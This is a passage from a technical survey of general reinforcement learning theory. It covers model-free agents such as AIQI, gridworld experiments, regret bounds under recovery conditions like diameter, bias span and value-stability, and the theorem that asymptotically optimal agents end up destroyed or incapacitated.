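The reason is the same as the one given earlier for geometric discounting, and it applies to every bounded horizon if the weights never increase. If, for some fixed $m$, the next $m$ steps always carry at least half of the remaining weight, losing a single reward of 1 lowers the value by at least $1/(2m)$, however old the agent is. In many communicating MDPs, an agent in the wrong state needs a few steps to get back, so this loss never becomes negligible.

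By contrast, Thompson sampling with a constant tolerance has sublinear regret in every finite communicating MDP in its class under the subgeometric discount. The theorem for Inq does not allow this discount.

The earlier MDP with two loops shows how the difference can affect regret. If Inq knows this MDP and discounts with $\gamma = 0.9$, it stays in the worse loop forever, so its regret grows linearly although its value gap is always zero. A Thompson sampling agent with the subgeometric discount eventually leaves that loop, and its regret stops growing.

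The stronger convergence does not make up for this, because weak optimality or optimality in mean is enough for sublinear regret in a recoverable environment under either of these discounts. Strong optimality matters if one cares about the agent's value at every late step.

For a finite class of finite communicating MDPs, a designer can reduce the conflict by choosing $\gamma$ close enough to 1. David Blackwell proved in 1962 that, in any finite MDP, the policies that are optimal for all sufficiently large $\gamma$ also have the highest long-run average reward. With such a $\gamma$, the probability that a strongly optimal agent takes an action that reduces this average goes to zero, so its regret is sublinear even if the MDP is not recoverable. In an infinite class, there may be no single $\gamma$ large enough for every environment.

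### AIQI, an agent without a model of the environment

Inq and most other agents in this theory learn which environment they are in and then plan. *A Model-Free Universal AI* presents Universal AI with Q-Induction (AIQI), an agent that instead predicts how much reward it will receive after each possible action if it then continues to behave as usual. It takes the action with the highest predicted reward, except that with a small fixed probability $\tau$ it chooses an action uniformly at random.

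AIQI learns from returns, which are discounted sums of reward over $H$ steps, rounded down to a multiple of $1/M$. A return becomes known only after its $H$ steps have passed, so the agent cannot use its most recent returns. It therefore uses $N$ separate Bayesian predictors, with $N \ge H$. Each predictor handles one step in every $N$, so all its earlier returns are known when it is next used.

The theorem assumes geometric discounting and covers any tolerance $\varepsilon > 0$. If the parameters are strict enough for $\varepsilon$ and the predictors meet the condition below, then with probability 1 the value gap eventually stays below any number larger than $\varepsilon$. For $\gamma = 0.95$ and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the theorem allows a random action once every 2,000 steps, 149-step returns in units of 1/2,000, and 226 predictors.

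The proof first shows that the agent's predictions become accurate for its own behaviour. Because AIQI takes every action with probability at least $\tau/|\mathcal{A}|$, where $|\mathcal{A}|$ is the number of actions, even a long series of unusual actions has positive probability. The predictions must therefore also become accurate after any such series of up to $L = N - H + 1$ steps. At each history, the chosen action is then nearly the best one for an agent that afterwards continues as AIQI. Let $\delta_1$ be the remaining one-step loss, meaning the highest value after any first action minus the agent's own value. The value gap $\Delta$ satisfies

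$$\Delta(h_{<t}) \le \gamma\, \mathbb{E}\bigl[\Delta(h_{1:t})\bigr] + \delta_1(h_{<t}),$$

where the expectation is over the next percept after a suitable action. Applying this inequality $L$ times leaves at most $\gamma^L$ plus a discounted sum of expected one-step losses.

With the parameters above and two actions, $L$ is 78. The argument in the proof applies only once the total variation error of the predictions is below about $10^{-281}$, because it has to cover sequences of 78 random actions that almost never occur. The agent may do well much earlier, but the theorem does not give a time.

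The condition on the predictors, called a grain of truth, is that each predictor's class must contain the true distribution of returns under AIQI's own policy. That policy depends on the predictors, so the condition is circular. A class of computable predictors will generally not work, because the agent that combines them all is incomputable. The known solution uses a reflective oracle, which answers questions about programs that may consult the oracle, and answers at random where any definite answer would lead to a contradiction. If the class contains every predictor that a program with such an oracle can estimate, it also contains the correct one for AIQI in any environment that such a program can estimate.

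AIQI's guarantee is weaker than Inq's, because AIQI never reduces its exploration probability. In a bandit with one arm worth 1 and another worth 0, the agent above keeps pulling the bad arm once every 4,000 steps, which adds 250 to its regret every million steps. In any recoverable environment, its regret per step is at most $\varepsilon$ in the limit, but regret can still grow linearly. A smaller $\varepsilon$ reduces the loss but requires longer returns, more predictors and rarer exploration. The guarantee is still stronger than any deterministic policy can achieve in all deterministic computable environments, since the 2011 proof rules out every tolerance below 1/4.

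AIQI has the same conflict with recoverability. The theorem extends to other discount functions only if their weights fall at least roughly as fast as geometric weights, so the horizon is again bounded.

AIQI also learns less than Inq from the behaviour of others. Suppose each round has two steps. Taking action 1 at both steps gives a reward of 1, taking it only at the first gives 0, and starting with any other action gives 0.2. Another policy has produced all the data so far, and after starting with action 1 it took action 1 again only 10% of the time. AIQI's predictors then estimate the value of starting with action 1 at 0.1 and of any other start at 0.2, before discounting. If AIQI takes over, it will start with the wrong action until it has learned from its own behaviour. An agent that had learned the environment's rules from the same data would immediately start taking action 1 at both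 steps.

The same paper proves a result for Self-AIXI, an agent that Elliot Catt and colleagues introduced in 2023. Self-AIXI learns a model of its environment and a model of its own policy, and uses both to estimate the value of each action. The original proof of its asymptotic optimality relied on strong assumptions, which Cole Wyeth criticised in 2025 as unjustified. The inequality above shows that Self-AIXI is strongly $\varepsilon$-optimal without those assumptions if it explores at random with a constant probability. Its environment class must still contain the true environment, and its policy class must still contain the agent's own policy.

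### Gridworld experiments

Researchers have tested simplified versions of several of these agents in small gridworlds. *AIXIjs* describes its 2017 experiments as the first, to its author's knowledge, to compare general reinforcement learning agents in non-trivial settings.

| | 2017 | 2019 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source | *Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* | Cohen and colleagues | *A Model-Free Universal AI* |
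| Main grid | 10 × 10 | 10 × 10 and 20 × 20 | 4 × 4 |
| Agents | Bayes-optimal, Thompson sampling, knowledge-seeking, simplest-first | Inq, BayesExp, Thompson sampling | AIQI, approximate AIXI |
| Runs per agent | 50 | 50 | 8 |
| Planning horizon | 6 steps, 10 in one test | 6 steps | 12 steps for AIXI, no planning for AIQI |

All three papers plot performance as curves and do not list final scores. The results below are therefore rankings.

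In the 2017 grid, the agent starts in a corner and can move in four directions or stand still. It observes only which neighbouring tiles are walls. One tile contains a dispenser that gives a reward of 100 with probability 0.75 at each step. Walking over an empty tile gives a reward of -1, and bumping into a wall gives -10. An agent that finds the dispenser and stays there receives an average reward of 75 per step.

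The experiments used two model classes with uniform priors. In the first, the agent knows the maze and considers 100 environments, one for each possible location of the dispenser. In the second, the walls and payout probabilities are also unknown, and the agent models each tile separately.

Thompson sampling did worse than the Bayes-optimal agent, although only Thompson sampling has a general guarantee of asymptotic optimality. One reason is that Thompson sampling follows the optimal policy for a sampled environment, which goes to one tile and waits there. In the first model class, a single step without a reward cuts the odds of that location to a quarter of their previous value, so most of the waiting is wasted. The Bayes-optimal agent keeps moving to unvisited tiles.

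The planner had an even larger effect. It searched six steps ahead, but with $\gamma = 0.99$ those steps carry only about 6% of the discount weight. At most 28 of the 100 tiles lie within six steps of the starting corner. When the agent sampled a dispenser location farther away, it could not plan a route there and did nothing useful. Thompson sampling came closer to the Bayes-optimal agent when both could search ten steps ahead and had 100 milliseconds per action, because planning in one environment takes less computation than planning in a mixture.

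The ranking is consistent with the theorems. The first model class has only one dispenser, and every other tile reduces reward, so a Bayes-optimal agent has nothing good enough to settle for. In an illustration with the second model class on a 20 × 20 grid, the agent settled for an inferior dispenser and never found the better one, as Orseau's analysis would predict.

The knowledge-seeking agents also behaved much as the theory suggests. With the first model class, only the random payouts remained unpredictable after an agent found the dispenser, so the entropy-seeking agents stayed there. The information-seeking agent had nothing more to learn and wandered at random. With the second class, the information-seeking agent explored considerably more of the maze than the entropy-seeking agents did. In one run it ignored the dispenser and had discovered more than 90% of the maze by step 440.

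An agent that always acts on the simplest environment not yet ruled out did better than the Bayes-optimal agent when the dispenser always gave a reward. The experimenters ranked locations by their position in the grid, which put tiles near the starting corner first. The result therefore reflects this ordering more than any general advantage of preferring simple hypotheses.

Cohen and colleagues used the same software to test Inq, with $\eta = 1$ and again a planning horizon of six steps, which also limited expeditions to six steps. Inq and BayesExp performed comparably in both grids. Thompson sampling did about as well as they did in the smaller grid but worse in the larger one. Cohen and colleagues attribute this to the planning limit, which matters more in the larger grid because at most 28 of its 400 tiles lie within six steps of the corner.

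They conclude that inquisitiveness is a practical and effective exploration strategy for manageable model classes. The tests support this for mazes where exploring mostly means visiting new tiles. The tests do not show an advantage of strong over weak optimality, since Inq did no better than BayesExp. The two notions differ only in how often large gaps recur in the distant future, which is hard to measure with 50 short runs.

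The 2026 experiments compare AIQI with an approximation of AIXI on three tasks: reaching a goal in a 4 × 4 grid, playing rock-paper-scissors against a predictable opponent, and playing a three-card version of poker. Both agents used the same method for predicting sequences. AIQI achieved higher rewards for the same computing time in all three tasks, mainly because it does not plan. To save time, the experimenters had reduced approximate AIXI's planning in the grid to 40 simulated futures per decision, and they note that approximate AIXI can reach optimal performance with orders of magnitude more computation.

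AIQI's theorem also does not cover the version that was tested. That version started with almost entirely random actions and gradually reduced their share to a minimum of 1%. It also used a period $N$ equal to $H$, but the proof requires $N$ to be larger than $H$. The comparison did not include Inq, BayesExp or Thompson sampling, so it does not show how AIQI's exploration compares with theirs.

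## Stronger recovery conditions and the regret rates they allow

The theorem of Leike and colleagues shows that regret grows more slowly than the number of steps, but it doesn't give a rate. A rate requires limits on how much reward a mistake can lose and on how much the agent has to learn.

Suppose an agent earns a reward of 1/2 per step at home, and pressing a button either raises the reward to 1 forever (the good environment) or stops all reward for $L$ steps (the bad one). If the agent first presses the button at step $s \le L$, then by step $L$ it has lost about $s/2$ in the good environment or about $(L-s)/2$ in the bad one. The larger loss is at least $L/4$, so no sublinear regret bound holds for all values of $L$ at once, even though each value gives only two environments.

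Limiting the harm a mistake can do is also not enough to guarantee one sublinear regret bound for a whole class of environments. In the earlier class where a finite string determines the rewarded action at each step, a wrong action has no later effect, but there are too many strings for any single sublinear bound to hold for all of them.

The conditions below start with finite MDPs and become more general. In this literature, $T$ usually denotes the number of steps, $S$ the number of states and $A$ the number of actions.

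### The diameter of an MDP

Jaksch, Ortner and Auer (2010), in *Near-optimal Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning*, base their bounds on the diameter of an MDP. This is the number $D$ from the earlier argument for communicating MDPs: the expected number of steps that the quickest policy needs between the two states that are farthest apart. Their algorithm, UCRL2, is optimistic and works without discounting:

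1. For every state and action, estimate the mean reward and the transition probabilities from the data so far.
2. Consider all MDPs that lie within confidence intervals around these estimates. After $N$ visits to a state-action pair, the width of its intervals is proportional to $1/\sqrt{N}$.
3. Find a policy that is nearly optimal in the most favourable of these MDPs.
4. Follow this policy until the number of visits to some state-action pair has doubled, then return to step 1.

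With probability at least $1-\delta$, the regret of UCRL2 after $T$ steps is at most

$$34\,D S\sqrt{A T \ln(T/\delta)} .$$

Regret here is the difference between $T\rho^*$ and the agent's total reward over $T$ steps, where $\rho^*$ is the highest long-run average reward. The expected reward of the best policy for exactly $T$ steps exceeds $T\rho^*$ by at most a constant times $D$, so in a communicating MDP $T\rho^*$ is almost the same benchmark as the one used so far.

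In the proof, the diameter bounds how much reward the agent can lose by being in the wrong state. By the same argument as for communicating MDPs, the best total reward over any fixed number of steps in the optimistic MDP differs between two states by at most $D$. If the total error in the transition probabilities for some action is $x$, the agent therefore overestimates its future reward by at most $xD/2$. After $N$ visits, $x$ is of order $\sqrt{S/N}$, and the sum of $1/\sqrt{N}$ over all $T$ steps is of order $\sqrt{SAT}$. Multiplying $D$, $\sqrt{S}$ and $\sqrt{SAT}$ gives $DS\sqrt{AT}$.

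Jaksch and colleagues also prove a lower bound. If $S$ and $A$ are at least 10, $D \ge 20\log_A S$ and $T \ge DSA$, then for every algorithm there is an MDP of that size and diameter in which its expected regret is at least $0.015\sqrt{DSAT}$.

The table shows what happens when the diameter grows tenfold, for ten states, ten actions, $\delta = 0.05$ and $T = 10^{14}$.

| | $D = 20$ | $D = 200$ | Increase |
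|---|---|---|---|
| Lower bound for every algorithm | 6.7 million | 21 million | 3.2 times |
| Upper bound for UCRL2 | 1.3 trillion | 13 trillion | 10 times |

The upper bound on regret per step rises from about 1.3% to about 13% of the maximum reward. Bringing it back to 1.3% would take slightly more than 100 times as many steps, because the bound depends on $D/\sqrt{T}$.

In any fixed MDP, regret eventually grows much more slowly than $\sqrt{T}$. Jaksch and colleagues show that the expected regret of UCRL2 is at most of order $D^2S^2A\ln(T)/g$ plus a constant that depends on the MDP, where $g$ is the gap in average reward between the best policies and the next best. The lower bound allows a different MDP for each $T$, so the gap can shrink as $T$ grows.

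### The span of the bias

The diameter accounts for the time needed to reach every state, including states that a good policy never has to visit. Suppose staying at home gives a reward of 1 at every step. The agent can also search for a cellar. Searching gives no reward and succeeds with probability 0.001 per step. From the cellar, the agent can return home in one step, also without reward. The diameter is 1,000, but an agent in the cellar loses a reward of only 1 by having to return home.

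The bias of a state measures this loss. It is roughly the extra total reward an optimal policy can expect from starting in that state rather than in one drawn from its long-run distribution. The span of the bias, $\mathrm{sp}(h^*)$, is the difference between the highest and lowest biases. It is 1 in the example and never exceeds $D$. It is a better measure of recovery than $D$ because it reflects lost reward instead of travelling time.

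In 2009 Peter Bartlett and Ambuj Tewari replaced the diameter in the upper bound with a bound on the span. According to Jaksch and colleagues, their algorithm needs to know this bound, or else the dependence on $S$ gets worse. *Achieving Tractable Minimax Optimal Regret in Average Reward MDPs* (2024) removes this requirement. It presents a polynomial-time algorithm with regret of order

$$\sqrt{\mathrm{sp}(h^*)\,SAT}$$

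up to logarithmic factors, which matches the best lower bound. In the cellar example, replacing $D$ with the span reduces this expression by a factor of about 32. If the span grows tenfold, regret grows by a factor of about 3.2.

*Optimal Variance-Dependent Regret Bounds for Infinite-Horizon MDPs* (2026) proves that any algorithm that is not given the span must still incur initial regret of order $\mathrm{sp}(h^*)^2 SA$. The proof resembles the button example. In one MDP, a region with a reward of 1 per step lies behind a long delay, so the span $B$ is large. In a similar MDP, the span is only 1/2. An algorithm with regret below $T/2$ in the first must have regret of order $B$ in the second, because it has to search for a region that may not exist. If it were told that the span was at most 1/2, it could rule out the first MDP and stop searching.

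*Span-Agnostic Optimal Sample Complexity and Oracle Inequalities for Average-Reward RL* (2025) studies a different setting, in which the learner has a simulator, and achieves the optimal dependence on the span without knowing the span. The learner can sample transitions from any state, so it never has to recover from a mistake.

### When the agent must find the states

In general reinforcement learning, a summary of the history may serve as a state, even though the latest observation usually does not. A state representation is a rule that maps each history to a state. It is Markov if the state and the next action determine the distribution of the next state and reward. For example, an agent might have a list of representations in which the first keeps the last observation, the second keeps the last two, and so on, but not know how many observations it needs to remember.

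*Selecting the State-Representation in Reinforcement Learning* (2013) assumes that at least one representation in a known finite set is Markov, and assumes nothing about the others. *Optimal Regret Bounds for Selecting the State Representation in Reinforcement Learning* (2013) reports that BLB, the first algorithm for this setting, has regret of order $\sqrt{|\Phi|}\,T^{2/3}$, where $|\Phi|$ is the number of representations. Regret is measured against the optimal policy for any Markov representation in the set. The same paper improves the rate for finite sets to $\sqrt{T}$, the best possible rate for finite MDPs.

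*Competing with an Infinite Set of Models in Reinforcement Learning* (Nguyen, Maillard and colleagues, 2013) extends the $T^{2/3}$ rate to countably infinite sets of models. Its algorithm also doesn't need to guess the diameter. In BLB, guessing added a term to the bound that could be exponential in the diameter. Leike and colleagues cite this result as the known rate for a countable class of history-based environments, provided the resulting MDP is weakly communicating.

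The exponent 2/3 is typical of algorithms that separate exploration from exploitation, such as Hutter's policy for a fixed lifespan, which starts with random actions.

A countable class can have such a rate even though no uniform bound exists for the class of finite strings, because the rate holds for each environment but the constant can differ between environments. A representation that counts steps up to $n$ turns the environment for a string of length $n$ into an MDP with $n+1$ states. If $n$ equals $T$, this MDP has more states than the agent has had steps, so the factor in front of $T^{2/3}$ must depend on the true representation.

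### Hidden states

In a POMDP the agent can summarise its history by its belief, the probability it assigns to each hidden state. If it knows the POMDP, it can treat beliefs as the states of an MDP. There are usually infinitely many beliefs, and the agent may never return to exactly the same one, so the diameter is of little use, but the span of the bias can still be finite.

In the earlier hidden-switch example, an agent that cannot see its rewards and has lost track of the switch falls further behind at every step, so the bias has no finite span. If the agent can see its rewards, the span is at most a few rewards.

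In 2021 Mehdi Jafarnia-Jahromi and colleagues analysed a form of Thompson sampling for POMDPs with unknown transition probabilities but known observation probabilities. They proved regret of order $\log T$ for finitely many candidate POMDPs and, under further technical assumptions, $T^{2/3}$ up to logarithmic factors for a continuous range of candidates. Yi Xiong and colleagues obtained the $T^{2/3}$ rate in the same year with an optimistic algorithm that also learns the observation probabilities. Both analyses require the bias function to have bounded span over beliefs. Xiong and colleagues ensure this by assuming that every transition between hidden states has positive probability under every action, so the effect of an old belief fades quickly.

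Hidden states can be hard to learn even when recovery is fast. Suppose a lock has a ten-digit code and resets after every ten digits. Entering the right code gives a reward of 1 at the last digit, and everything else gives 0. If the agent sees after each digit whether the attempt is still correct, it needs about 45 failed attempts on average to find the code. If it sees only the final reward, it needs about five billion. In both cases a wrong digit loses the agent at most one reward, and it can start again within ten steps. Xiong and colleagues assume that the observation distributions of the hidden states are linearly independent. This excludes the lock without feedback, because its states "correct so far" and "wrong so far" produce the same observations until the last digit.

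### Reward averaging time

*Simple Agent, Complex Environment* (Dong, Van Roy and Zhou, 2021) studies an agent that uses a single fixed representation with $S$ agent states, which need not be Markov. The paper does not assume that the environment is an MDP or that it has a manageable number of hidden states. Its regret bound depends on how quickly the long-run performance of a reference policy becomes apparent.

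Let $\lambda_\pi$ be the long-run average reward of a policy $\pi$, and let $\lambda_\pi(h,T)$ be its expected average over the $T$ steps after history $h$. The reward averaging time $\tau_\pi$ is the smallest number such that

$$|\lambda_\pi(h,T) - \lambda_\pi| \le \frac{\tau_\pi}{T} \quad \text{for every history } h \text{ and every } T .$$

An agent that switches to $\pi$ after any history therefore loses at most $\tau_\pi$ in total compared with $\pi$'s long-run average. Dong and colleagues note that $\tau_\pi$ is essentially the span when $\pi$ is optimal.

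Their example is a service station where each customer pays \$1. Slow service is free but finishes in each step with probability 1/2, while fast service takes one step and costs \$0.50. The probability that a new customer arrives depends on the longest service time among the last dozen customers. Always choosing fast service is best and earns an average of \$0.50 per step in the long run. If the station has a bad reputation, customers arrive only about every ten steps, so serving twelve customers quickly to restore it takes about 120 steps. Over those steps, the station earns about \$54 less than it would at the long-run average, however long the agent previously provided slow service.

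The agent's state records only whether a customer is present. Two simpler agents never abandon slow service in this environment. One assumes that arrivals do not depend on its actions, and the other tests only a small increase in the share of fast service, which hardly improves the worst of twelve service times. In simulations, Dong and colleagues' agent learns to improve its reward.

It uses an optimistic form of Q-learning. For each agent state and action it stores a prediction of future discounted reward, adds a bonus that shrinks as $1/\sqrt{N}$ with the number of visits, and takes the action with the highest prediction. With a fixed planning horizon $H$, the main terms in its regret relative to $\pi$ are of order

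$$H^{3/2}\sqrt{SAT} + \frac{\tau_\pi}{H}\,T + \Delta\, T ,$$

up to logarithmic factors. A longer horizon makes learning slower but reduces the loss from short-sighted planning. Letting $H$ grow as $T^{1/5}$ makes both terms grow as $T^{4/5}$. The distortion $\Delta$ is the largest difference in optimal action value between two histories that the agent maps to the same state. It causes a loss that never shrinks. If the distortion is 0.05 at all sufficiently long horizons, for instance, the guarantee allows the agent to fall short of the highest long-run average by 0.2 per step.

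With zero distortion, regret grows at most as $T^{4/5}$ if the best policy that uses only the agent state has a finite averaging time. For ten states, two actions and an averaging time of 10, this bound takes effect only after about step $3 \times 10^{18}$, because until then it exceeds the number of steps. The horizon grows slowly, reaching 100 steps only around step $10^{10}$. Dong and colleagues acknowledge that such bounds are weak predictors of performance. In their simulations, the schedules used in the proof did much worse than smoother ones. They suspect that a better agent could improve the rate, but conjecture that $T^{2/3}$ is the limit.

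*Selecting Near-Optimal Approximate State Representations in Reinforcement Learning* (2014) also allows representations that are only approximately Markov, but its agent chooses among several of them.

### Value-stable environments

An agent can reach the best average reward in the limit even if there is no constant bound on the reward it loses while recovering. Ryabko and Hutter (2008), in *On the Possibility of Learning in Reactive Environments with Arbitrary Dependence*, let this loss grow with the agent's age, as long as it grows more slowly than that age.

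They call an environment value-stable if there are numbers $r^*_1, r^*_2, \dots$, whose average converges to the best long-run average reward, such that after every history $h_{<k}$ some policy satisfies

$$P\left(\sum_{i=k}^{k+n} (r^*_i - r_i) > d(k,\varepsilon) + n\varepsilon \;\middle|\; h_{<k}\right) \le \varphi(n,\varepsilon).$$

Here $d(k,\varepsilon)$ grows more slowly than $k$, and $\varphi(n,\varepsilon)$ has a finite sum over $n$ for every $\varepsilon > 0$. One can think of $r^*_i$ as the expected rewards of an agent that has acted optimally from the start. An agent that starts acting optimally only at step $k$ can match these rewards from then on, apart from a loss of $d(k,\varepsilon)$ and a small loss per step.

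Every finite communicating MDP is value-stable, as are passive environments such as sequence prediction. A finite POMDP is value-stable if some policy visits every hidden state infinitely often and every possible reward has positive probability in every state under every action. The endless corridor described earlier, where the agent is rewarded only at home, is not value-stable, because an agent that has walked away for $k$ steps needs $k$ steps to return. Adding a door straight home at every position makes it value-stable, even though it still has infinitely many states.

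Ryabko and Hutter prove that every countable class of value-stable environments has a policy whose average reward converges to the best possible with probability 1 in each of them. In the deterministic case, the policy assumes that the true environment is the first one on a list that is consistent with the history. From time to time it tries to obtain the higher average reward that would be possible in another environment. If it fails, it rejects that environment. These attempts continue after it has settled on the true environment, but the reward lost in recovering from them grows sublinearly, so their effect on the average is small.

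They show that this condition on $d$ cannot simply be relaxed to linear growth. Suppose action $a$ always gives a reward of 1. Action $b$ gives 0, unless the agent has at some point taken $b$ more times in a row than it has taken $a$ altogether, in which case $b$ may give 2. The class contains an environment where $b$ never gives 2 and, for every $s$, one where it can do so once the agent has taken $a$ at least $s$ times. After taking $a$ 1,000 times, the agent needs to take $b$ 1,001 times in a row to test for the higher reward. It must repeat such tests forever, and if $b$ never gives 2, each test lowers its average reward to 1/2 or less.

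There is no rate, since $d$, $\varphi$ and the position in the list can differ for every environment. The class must also be countable. In the class of all deterministic sequences that an agent might have to predict, every environment is value-stable and recovery loses at most one reward, but every deterministic policy is always wrong on some sequence.

Ryabko and Hutter use "recoverable" for a weaker condition than value-stability. It requires only that after any history some policy can still reach the best upper limit of the average reward, however long this takes. In a countable class of such environments, an agent can get arbitrarily close to the best average infinitely often, but its own average may fall far below the best in between. The corridor without the door is recoverable in this sense, but not in the sense of Leike and colleagues under the subgeometric or the quadratic discount.

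### Which conditions imply the 2016 definition

A bias with bounded span implies the 2016 definition if the discount weights never increase and the effective horizon grows without limit. Over any $n$ steps, no policy can expect more than $n\rho^* + \mathrm{sp}(h^*)$, and an optimal policy for average reward can expect at least $n\rho^* - \mathrm{sp}(h^*)$, whatever the starting state. Discounted reward is a weighted sum of such totals, with weights that add up to $\gamma_t$. Hence

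$$|V^*_t(s) - \rho^*| \le \mathrm{sp}(h^*)\,\frac{\gamma_t}{\Gamma_t} ,$$

and the right-hand side goes to zero. The argument also covers Markov representations with finitely many states if the resulting MDP is communicating, and POMDPs if the span over beliefs is bounded. It therefore confirms the claim of Leike and colleagues about POMDPs in those cases.

Value-stability and a finite averaging time only resemble the 2016 definition. They ensure that some policy can regain the best long-run average, but they do not limit how much extra reward an agent can get temporarily. In an example that is not from the literature, one action always gives a reward of 1/2. A second action gives 1 from the step $s$ at which the agent first takes it until step $2s$, and 0 afterwards. No policy has a long-run average above 1/2, and the first action achieves this average after any history without losing any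 reward. The environment is therefore value-stable, and the policy that always takes the first action has an averaging time of zero.

But an agent that used the second action at step 1 has an optimal value of 1/2 at every late step, while one that has not yet used it can still obtain about 3/4 under the quadratic discount and nearly 1 under the subgeometric one. The environment is therefore not recoverable in the 2016 sense. Regret against the best policy for $m$ steps is also linear for every agent, because that policy starts the second action at about step $m/2$ and gains $m/4$. Always taking the first action has no regret relative to the long-run average.

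Value-stability can also permit recovery that is too slow for the agent's horizon. If an agent needs $k^{0.9}$ steps to return after walking away for $k$ steps, its recovery time grows sublinearly in $k$. An agent that walks away for the first million steps then needs about 251,000 steps to return, but under the subgeometric discount the next 4,611 steps carry 90% of the remaining weight.

The "yes" entries in the table hold when the discount weights never increase and the horizon grows without limit. The rates leave out logarithmic factors, and all but the last use the long-run average as their benchmark.

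| Condition | What it says about recovery | Class of environments | Regret rate | Implies the 2016 definition? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finite diameter $D$ | Any state is at most $D$ expected steps away | Finite communicating MDPs | $DS\sqrt{AT}$ for UCRL2 | Yes |
| Finite bias span | A bad state costs at most $\mathrm{sp}(h^*)$ in total | Finite weakly communicating MDPs | $\sqrt{\mathrm{sp}(h^*)SAT}$ | Yes |
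| Weakly communicating MDP under an unknown representation | As for a finite bias span, once histories are mapped to states | Finite or countable sets of representations | $\sqrt{T}$ if finite, $T^{2/3}$ if countable | Yes, with finitely many states |
| Bounded bias span over beliefs | A bad belief has a bounded total cost | POMDPs that meet further conditions for learning | $T^{2/3}$ | Yes |
| Finite averaging time $\tau_\pi$ | Switching to $\pi$ costs at most $\tau_\pi$ in total | Any environment, with a fixed set of agent states | $T^{4/5}$ plus a linear term for distortion | No |
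| Value-stability | Recovery after $k$ steps costs less than any fixed fraction of $k$ in the long run | Countable classes of history-based environments | Sublinear, no rate | No |
| 2016 recoverability | Earlier behaviour has a vanishing effect on expected optimal value | Countable classes of history-based environments | Sublinear under the discount conditions, no rate | It is the definition |

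## What the guarantees mean when mistakes are permanent

The recovery conditions in the previous section limit how much reward a mistake can lose, but asymptotic optimality does not. An agent in a trap satisfies it because no action there is better than any other. In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) note that even an agent that has chosen hell counts as successful by this standard. They therefore group asymptotic optimality with approaches that assume all errors are recoverable.

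An agent that must succeed in every computable environment has to keep testing actions that might be traps. Suppose a machine gives a reward of 0.8 per step and has a red button that the agent has never pressed. In one computable environment, pressing the button raises the reward to 1 forever, and in another it destroys the machine. The two environments look the same to the agent until it presses the button. To be strongly asymptotically optimal in the first, it must eventually press the button, so it must also risk pressing it in the second. If the first press has no effect, the agent has to try again, because in another computable environment the button works only from the thousandth press onwards.

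### The destroyed-or-incapacitated theorem

Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, turn this observation into a theorem with two premises:

- The agent is strongly asymptotically optimal in the class of all environments with computable probability distributions, and the true environment $\mu$ belongs to that class.
- There is no heaven in $\mu$. With probability 1, the agent's value stays below some number smaller than 1 from some step onwards. The agent may still receive the maximum reward at infinitely many individual steps.

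The conclusion is that every event, with probability 1, either happens or becomes inaccessible. An event is any set of infinite histories that has a probability under the agent's policy and the environment.

An event is accessible infinitely often if some kind of situation recurs forever and gives the agent a real chance of causing the event. A program must be able to decide from the history whether the agent is in this kind of situation, and there must be a computable policy, a number of steps $k$ and a probability $\varepsilon > 0$ such that following the policy for $k$ steps from any such situation causes the event with probability above $\varepsilon$. Otherwise, the event becomes inaccessible.

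The paper's title refers to the agent's destruction. Cohen and colleagues deliberately leave the definition of destruction open, since the theorem covers all events. It could mean that all future rewards are 0, or that the agent's actions no longer affect what it observes. They call the agent incapacitated if its destruction becomes inaccessible. They reason that an advanced agent in the real world would have to lose many of its abilities before it had no way to destroy itself. They concede that "incapacitated" doesn't suit a chess program.

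### Why the agent tries everything

The proof depends on the lemma that a strongly optimal agent carries out every computable sequence of actions infinitely often from every recognisable situation that recurs forever.

The first case is a single action, such as pressing the button. Suppose the agent stands in front of the button infinitely often but presses it exactly $n-1$ times. Let $\nu$ be an environment that matches $\mu$ until the $n$th press and then gives reward 1 forever. The agent never makes that press, so it observes the same things in $\nu$ as in $\mu$. Whenever it stands in front of the button, the optimal value in $\nu$ is 1, but its own value stays below 1 by a fixed amount because $\mu$ has no heaven. The gap therefore does not go to zero in $\nu$, which contradicts asymptotic optimality.

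Longer sequences follow by induction. If the agent carries out the first $m-1$ actions of a sequence infinitely often, it is infinitely often one action away from completing it. By the argument for a single action, the agent must then take the last action infinitely often too.

The published proof treats the agent's behaviour in $\mu$ and $\nu$ as identical, which is not quite right for a random policy because the agent might still press the button later. Lévy's zero–one law fixes this. It implies that on histories where the agent never presses again, the conditional probability of a later press goes to zero, so the agent's values in the two environments converge.

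If destruction stays accessible, the agent carries out a dangerous sequence infinitely often, and each attempt destroys it with probability above $\varepsilon$. It survives $N$ separate attempts with probability at most $(1-\varepsilon)^N$, which goes to zero as $N$ grows. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the probability of surviving 500 attempts is below 0.7%.

### How much depends on each premise

The no-heaven premise is weak. A machine that gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.99 at every step satisfies it, because the value is always 0.99. The premise fails only if the agent receives almost the maximum reward almost all the time, and then it has no reason to try anything else.

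The environment class matters more. If the red button destroys the machine in every environment the agent considers possible, the agent never needs to press it. The proof requires the class to contain, for each untested sequence of actions, an environment where that sequence leads to heaven. The theorem therefore doesn't apply to an agent with reliable prior knowledge of what is dangerous.

"Incapacitated" also covers many harmless cases. A bandit agent counts as incapacitated from the start because nothing in a bandit can destroy it. An agent whose supervisor removes the red button after a while also counts. But not every case is harmless. For example, pressing the button at step $t$ might destroy the agent with probability $1/t$. Destruction then formally becomes inaccessible because the risk eventually falls below every fixed $\varepsilon$, but pressing the button at step 1,000 still carries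 a one-in-a-thousand risk.

The theorem also gives no time by which destruction will happen. In the small class used earlier to show that Thompson sampling isn't strongly optimal, an agent that has tested the path at steps 10 and 7,000 waits about $2^{7000}$ draws before testing it again. If each test had a 10% chance of destroying the agent, it would survive the first two with probability 0.81, and the third would be too far off to matter in practice.

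### Weak optimality and optimality in mean

Cohen and colleagues state a similar theorem for weakly optimal agents, which requires the situation that gives access to the event to recur at a positive share of all steps. They prove that the agent can't spend a positive share of all steps one action short of completing an untried sequence. They then conclude that the agent is in that position only finitely often, which does not follow.

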